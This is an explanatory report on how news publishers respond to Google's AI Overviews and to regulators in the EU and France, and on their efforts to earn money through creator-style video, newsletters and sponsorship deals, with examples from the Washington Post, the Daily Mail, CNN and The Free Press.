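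Google started by testing the opt-out with a limited number of British sites and said it would extend it worldwide, which is a larger effect than a national regulator usually achieves. But the order only gives publishers control over their content and does not require Google to pay them. A publisher that stays in AI Overviews because it can't afford to leave still gets no payment for its content unless it belongs to one of Google's pilots.

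### Europe considers whether that is enough

The European Commission opened a formal investigation in December 2025 into Google's use of publishers' content for AI Overviews and AI Mode. It is also examining the use of creators' YouTube videos to train AI, so publishers and creators share a complaint. One of the Commission's main concerns was that publishers could not refuse the use of their content, and Google's new opt-out partly addresses this.

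The European Commission has sent publishers a questionnaire, due 28 August 2026, asking whether Google's AI opt-out goes far enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*). If most publishers say that they have the right to opt out but cannot afford to use it, the Commission will have a reason to ask for more than an opt-out.

French publishers have since added to the case. Google launched AI Overviews in France on 22 July 2026, much later than in most of Europe. *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by the end of October, five groups representing French magazines, trade titles and online publishers had sent the Commission evidence from the launch. The late launch gives investigators recent traffic data from before and after, but three months that include the summer holidays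 are a poor basis for comparison. Le Monde's report of no loss so far also counts against the publishers' case.

The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue. Google's parent, Alphabet, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, so the maximum fine is around $40 billion. Actual fines have been far smaller, and the money goes to the EU budget. Publishers would benefit only if the Commission also changed what Google may do, or if publishers used its findings to claim damages in national courts.

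Stanciuc (2026) reports in *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* that a French press trade association has asked the national competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, to make Google pay publishers for AI Overviews. The request follows a July ruling against Meta. It has a better chance in France than it would in most countries because French law gives press publishers a right to payment when online services reuse their work, and the Autorité fined Google €500 million in 2021 and €250 million in 2024 in disputes over that right. If the Autorité did order payment, a price based on lost visits would require a count of how many visits each Overview had displaced, and Google has most of the data.

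## Whether publishers can earn money by working like creators

Publishers can earn some money by working like creators, but most of the projects they launched in 2025 and 2026 sell sponsorship around football, personal finance and lifestyle rather than news. Advertisers spend heavily on creators but are wary of those who cover politics. When a show succeeds, its presenter can usually demand most of the revenue or leave.

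### How creators earn

The simplest source of income is a share of advertising revenue. YouTube sells advertisements around a video and, on its standard terms, pays the creator 55% of the revenue. If advertisers pay $6 per thousand views, a video with a million views brings in $6,000, of which the creator gets $3,300. Short vertical videos usually earn far less per view.

In a sponsorship, a company pays to have its product mentioned or to put its name on a series. The two sides agree on the price beforehand, so a week of low traffic from recommendation feeds does less immediate damage to revenue.

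Subscriptions suit writers and podcasters with a small, devoted following. Substack takes 10% of what readers pay. A writer with 2,500 subscribers at $8 a month collects $240,000 a year and keeps $216,000 before card fees. A newsroom that costs $5 million a year would need about 52,000 subscribers at the same price.

Creators also earn two kinds of commission. A platform, broadcaster or publisher may pay them a fee to make a series, and an online shop may pay them a percentage of the price when someone buys through their link. The second kind works much better for a creator who reviews headphones than for one who reports on courts.

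Publishers can earn money in all these ways too, but shares of advertising revenue alone won't replace much of what they have lost. At $3.30 per thousand views, the hypothetical site that lost $51,600 a month when its search traffic fell would need 15.6 million YouTube views a month to replace the money. At the same rate, the Washington Post's main channel would have earned about $68,000 from its views in January 2026. That is a significant sum for a small company, such as the one Dave Jorgenson set up after leaving the Post, but a very small one for a national newsroom.

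### How much of the advertising money is for news

Advertising money draws publishers to this market. The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade body for online advertising, estimated that American advertisers spent $13.9 billion on creators in 2021 and $29.5 billion in 2024, and would spend $37 billion in 2025. Digiday's *Inside The Daily Mail’s creator-led content playbook* cites the $37 billion to explain why the Mail's owner wants to be in the business.

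The IAB's April 2026 update kept the figure of $37 billion for 2025 and projected spending of $44 billion for 2026, according to Marketing Dive. The 2025 figure may match the forecast because the forecast was very accurate, or because the IAB reused the number without measuring spending again. The trade body also has an interest in a growing market.

Some accounts exaggerate the estimate. TV Technology's headline *IAB: Creator Economy Ad Spend Now Dwarfs Ad Spend for Total Media Industry* is wrong, because the article compares growth rates. The IAB found that spending on creators was growing about four times as fast as the media industry overall. Advanced Television's *Creator advertising now a core media channel* (2026) puts internet advertising at $294.6 billion in 2025, so creators received the equivalent of about an eighth of it. Creator spending grew by 26% that year, less than twice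 the 13.9% growth in internet advertising overall. Its growth is slowing. Spending on creators rose by about 28% a year between 2021 and 2024, and the IAB forecasts an 18% rise for 2026 in its *2026 Outlook Study* (2026).

Only a small part of the $37 billion could have paid for news. Much creator advertising sells products such as cosmetics, games and kitchen equipment, and the companies behind them want their ads to appear with cheerful content. Kurt Stadelman, who manages talent at the creator marketing firm Pearpop, calls news "probably the most difficult category" for a creator. He says brands worry about content that is consistently political or controversial (Mercante, 2026, *Creators say it's difficult to make money from news*). Brendan Feldman, who runs news partnerships at YouTube, also describes a "sensitivity" about deals with news creators. The creators themselves turn down some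 offers because a sponsor whose politics clash with theirs could drive viewers away.

Each 1% of the total is worth $370 million. If news creators received 3%, they would share about $1.1 billion, less than half of the New York Times's annual revenue. The 3% is only an illustration, but given what Stadelman and Feldman say about advertisers, a share as high as 10% would be surprising.

The other 97% is still relevant to publishers. Newspapers have long used travel, motoring and fashion pages to attract advertisers who didn't want to appear beside war reports, and the income helped pay for that reporting. A creator who reviews cars now competes for the same advertisers but has no foreign bureau to fund. Publishers who make lifestyle videos with creators are trying to rebuild this subsidy for news.

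### Readers who pay individuals

Subscriptions would free news creators from nervous sponsors, and some readers pay individual creators. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 audience survey, 56% of people who pay for online news pay a traditional news organisation. Among those who pay, 21% in the United States and 29% in Canada give money to an individual.

These are shares of a small group, the people who pay for online news. Even if one American adult in five paid, 21% of them would be about 4% of adults. The categories can also overlap, since a person can subscribe to both the New York Times and a former Times columnist's newsletter. So the 21% doesn't show how many readers publishers have lost to individuals.

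Individual creators are serious competitors for the same household budget. Two newsletters at $8 a month cost $16, which is more than many newspapers charge for an introductory digital subscription. The share of people who pay for online news is flat at 17%, so a creator who gains a subscriber has a fair chance of taking one from somebody else. Publishers have the advantage of range, because a reader who wants politics, sport and a crossword would need several creators to replace one newspaper.

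### What publishers planned and what they launched

In the Reuters Institute's January survey, executives said what they planned to do about creators during 2026. They could choose more than one answer.

| Plan | Share of executives |
|---|---|
| Have their own journalists behave more like creators | 76% |
| Form partnerships with creators, for example to distribute content | 50% |
| Hire creators | 31% |
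| Set up creator studios or joint ventures | 28% |

The most popular plan, having staff journalists work like creators, is also the cheapest because they are already on the payroll. It goes with a move into video. When Newman asked which formats would matter more, video had a net score of +79, and among platforms YouTube had +74.

Newsletters are an easy way for publishers to try working like creators. In February 2026 the Washington Post started Verified, in which Dylan Wells, formerly one of its political reporters, covers the creator economy. Axios' *The Washington Post launches creator-led newsletter on Beehiiv* (2026) notes that the Post put it on Beehiiv, a newsletter service that independent journalists use, and that the Wall Street Journal, the Economist, the Financial Times and the New Yorker were experimenting on Substack. Ownership of the email list matters most in these arrangements,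 because a writer who leaves with the list takes the readers too, while a publisher that keeps it can give the newsletter to someone else.

The Post has been more ambitious with partnerships. Its first idea was Ripple, a 2025 plan to publish opinion pieces from other newspapers, popular Substack writers and eventually nonprofessionals. Mediaite's *Washington Post Planning to Bring in ‘Nonprofessional Writers’* describes an AI editor that would coach the amateurs and a "story strength tracker" for their drafts. The articles would appear on the Post's site, but outside its paywall and apart from its own opinion section. Ripple would therefore have brought in no subscription income directly, and the Post would have needed advertising, or readers who later subscribed, to make money from it.

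A different project, a network of video creators, reached the public in spring 2026. In its first series, Let's Talk Numbers, the personal finance creator JC Rodriguez asks people in the street about their money. Digiday's *After newsroom cuts, The Washington Post turns to creator-led video deals* reports that the Post pays a creator to make six to ten videos, which both sides publish, and that they share the sponsorship. Samsung was the first sponsor. The creators use their own equipment and keep ownership of the series. "That saves us all a lot of money," said Sara Kehaulani Goo, who runs the network. About half a dozen creators were to take part.

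Goo declined to give figures, but the scale can't be large yet. If the Post kept $10,000 for every sponsored video, six creators making ten videos each would bring in $600,000. The newspaper reportedly lost about $100 million in 2024, and it would need 10,000 such videos a year to cover a loss of that size. The launch came weeks after the Post laid off about a third of its staff, according to Net Influencer's *The Washington Post Launches Creator-Led Video Series, Shares IP Ownership With Creators*. Goo says the network had been in preparation for eight months, is unrelated to the cuts and is meant to raise money for the newsroom.

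The network was still running in June, when Goo was due to speak about it at an industry event. *Creator collaboration* (2026), Digital Content Next's description of the session, says the Post is building infrastructure to help brands "scale messaging through trusted independent creators". This service for advertisers could make money even if few of the videos' viewers ever read the Post.

### Creators on the payroll

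DMG Media, owner of the Daily Mail, has gone furthest in hiring creators. In October 2025 it launched two businesses, DMG New Media for social news and entertainment brands and Creator Media for presenters. The Media Leader's *‘Trust us and test us’* reports that they started with the Mail's following of 150 million across platforms, and that Nick Moar, 23, leads DMG New Media. YPulse's *DMG Media, the publisher behind the Daily Mail, is going all-in* (2026) reports that the company had put more than two dozen creators on its payroll by April 2026.

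Hannah Blake, the commercial head of the two businesses, told Press Gazette that 65% to 70% of the Mail's audience on TikTok and Instagram belongs to Gen Z, people born from the late 1990s onwards. But the Mail earns very little from a follower who watches a prank on TikTok until a sponsor pays to be part of the video. Someone who follows several accounts is also counted several times in the 150 million.

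According to a notice published by the AOP, the company's offer to advertisers includes sponsorship of existing viral formats, new series made to order and long-term partnerships with channels about games, money or lifestyle. A "social studio" will also run a client's own channels from start to finish. Running a client's channels is advertising agency work, which can earn money without the Mail publishing anything and depends more on the staff's skill than on the newspaper's readers.

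Selling formats also gives the Mail some protection when presenters leave. If viewers come for a quiz or a recurring challenge, the Mail can replace the presenter and keep the sponsor. That is harder with commentary, because viewers come for the presenter's views.

The Mail continued to expand in August 2026, when it hired Mike Rothman, previously president of the American news company The Dispatch, to run its North American business. *Daily Mail brings on exec as it plans video expansion* (Tani, 2026) reports that the Mail's plans include more direct advertising and new shows based on its journalism. More hiring shows that the owners still believe in the strategy, but it is little evidence of whether the first two dozen creators have covered their salaries. The Mail has also been promoting games and its app and adjusting its paywall to each reader's behaviour, so it isn't relying on creators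 alone.

CNN took a slightly different approach and built a programme around a group of creators. Arab News' *CNN announces new show, ‘CNN Creators’* (2025) described a half-hour weekly show on CNN International, starting on 23 October 2025, about subjects such as AI, art, sport and social trends. CNN planned to make it a permanent series in early 2026. In January, CNN (2026) listed it among its operations in the Gulf, and a later notice in the Gulf Times still included it among CNN's initiatives with Media City Qatar, the state-backed media zone that houses its Doha operation. The show has therefore outlasted its trial run, but few publishers could copy the arrangement, and being on the television schedule does not prove that young people watch it.

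The Independent, a British news site, works with Adam Clery, a YouTuber who explains football. Football suits a joint project because there are matches to discuss every week, viewers return even when there is no major news, and advertisers such as bookmakers and boot manufacturers have little reason to avoid the content. Clery brings an existing audience, and the Independent can offer production help and a sales team. It's unclear how many of his viewers will ever read the Independent's political coverage.

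Public radio offers a smaller example closer to news. In the summer of 2026, New York Public Radio and URL Media, a network of community news outlets, announced a project on creator-led events and ways to earn revenue from them (Poynter, 2026). The two had already promoted live events together, including one about Zohran Mamdani's first 100 days as mayor. Ticket buyers pay the organisers directly, so no platform's advertising rules apply, but the size of the venue limits how many tickets they can sell.

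The larger publishers have another reason to sell sponsorship rather than wait for a share of YouTube's advertising revenue. Gabriel Dorosz, advertising lead at the news media association INMA, warns against building a business on "rented audiences", which a platform can take away. In Digiday's *Media Briefing*, Dorosz recommends selling branded video and sponsorship packages that draw on a publisher's own data about its readers. People Inc. and Ziff Davis, another large American publisher, both earned less from display advertising in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, which gives them good reason to seek revenue that doesn't depend on visits to their pages.

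### Who keeps the money when a show succeeds

Whether publishers profit from working like creators depends a great deal on the contract. Vox Media, an American digital publisher, shares podcast revenue with its hosts. In deals of this kind the talent usually takes the larger share, but this can still be better for the publisher than paying a salary.

A hypothetical publisher could offer a presenter one of two contracts. Under the first, the publisher pays $120,000 a year for the presenter's salary and production and keeps all the revenue. Under the second, the presenter pays for production and takes 70% of the revenue, while the publisher keeps 30% and spends $20,000 on selling advertisements.

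| Annual revenue from the show | Publisher's result with a salary | Publisher's result with a 30% share |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | −$60,000 | −$2,000 |
| $143,000 | $23,000 | $22,900 |
| $400,000 | $280,000 | $100,000 |

Paying a salary looks better for the publisher when a show is a hit, but most shows aren't. If the publisher launches ten shows, and eight earn $60,000 each and two earn $400,000 each, it makes $80,000 in total by paying salaries and $184,000 by sharing revenue.

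Paying salaries becomes much riskier once the two successful presenters find out what they are worth. If both leave, the publisher loses $480,000 a year on the eight failing shows until it can close them. If both stay but insist on 70%, it still loses $280,000. A publisher that pays salaries has to cover the losses on its failed shows and may not keep its successful ones, which is roughly the position the Post was in when Jorgenson left.

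The Post's video network avoids that by leaving ownership with the creator from the start. Goo says keeping the rights would mean high fixed salaries, heavy spending on production or large guarantees. But the Post also gives up most of the long-term gain. It pays for the early episodes, checks them and shows them to its audience, but if Rodriguez becomes famous, he can take the series to another sponsor. Each video also appears on his channel, so some of the Post's viewers will probably follow him there.

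Such partnerships make most sense when the publisher supplies something the creator can't easily get alone. A new presenter needs a sales team, legal advice and an introduction to a large audience much more than a presenter with two million subscribers does. Publishers are therefore likely to get their best terms from creators who are not yet well known, but they will have to accept that many of these creators will never find a large audience.

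### The cost to a publisher's reputation

The Post is trying to turn its editorial standards into a selling point. Its staff use AI tools to examine a creator's past videos for anything that might embarrass a sponsor, confirm credentials such as medical degrees and check the facts in each video before publication. These checks address the brands' fears, but they take staff time, which reduces the saving from having creators use their own equipment.

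Checks before publication can't cover everything a creator does. Even if Rodriguez's series is accurate in every detail, a partner can still embarrass the Post by posting something offensive on a personal account the next day. Goo says the same tools can monitor what creators post, though those who went independent to escape supervision may not like that.

Sponsorship creates another difficulty. Blake told Press Gazette that people turn to creators when deciding what to buy because of "real trust", the feeling that they know the person. A newspaper that sells advertisers the use of that trust risks some of its own credibility. The risk is small when a comedian promotes a phone, but much larger when someone who explains the economy promotes an investment app.

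Personality is hardest to combine with impartiality. Viewers follow a presenter partly for their reactions, but a reporter who has spent a year reacting to politics on camera will find it harder to convince both sides that an election story is fair. Broadcasters with a legal duty of impartiality have the most to lose. This is less of a problem for a newspaper with an open political position, and a tabloid such as the Mail may not consider it a problem.

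More than 79% of Americans in a Syracuse University study cited by Mercante saw a "meaningful difference" between independent news creators and traditional journalists, though the figure doesn't show which they preferred. A publisher whose journalists become indistinguishable from creators would lose that difference and have to compete with individuals who have lower costs and more freedom.

This may explain why so many of the projects avoid politics. Football and household budgets are easier to sell, and a presenter's opinions about them don't harm the political desk. Publishers who choose these subjects protect their income and reputation but do little to bring young people back to the news.

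### The sale of The Free Press

One creator's business did well enough for a traditional media company to buy it. Bari Weiss resigned from the New York Times opinion section in 2020 and started a Substack newsletter the next year. It grew into The Free Press, a commentary and reporting site that often criticises the mainstream media. In October 2025 Paramount, which owns CBS, bought The Free Press for about $150 million and made Weiss editor-in-chief of CBS News.

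The Free Press had about 170,000 paying subscribers and reportedly earned more than $15 million a year from subscriptions. Paramount paid nearly $900 per paying subscriber, or up to ten times annual subscription revenue. At the time, the New York Times Company traded at three to four times its revenue. But the price is a poor guide to what other newsletters are worth, because Paramount was also acquiring Weiss. Subscribers who had signed up for her might have cancelled if she left, and giving her a senior job was one way to prevent that.

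The Free Press had become a small publisher by the time it was sold. Weiss had taken money from investors and hired editors and reporters, so she had many of a publisher's costs. Most successful creators have nothing comparable to sell. Someone who buys a one-person channel gets old videos and a list of followers who may not like the creator's replacement.

Paramount also took on Weiss's public reputation. In December 2025 she postponed a report on 60 Minutes, CBS's best-known news programme, about a prison in El Salvador to which the United States had sent deportees. She said it needed more work. Sharyn Alfonsi, the correspondent, told colleagues that the decision was political, and CBS broadcast the report in January. Editors often hold stories back, but viewers seldom know the editors' names. Weiss had spent years sharing her opinions with a large audience, so her critics and supporters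 both already had an explanation for her decision.
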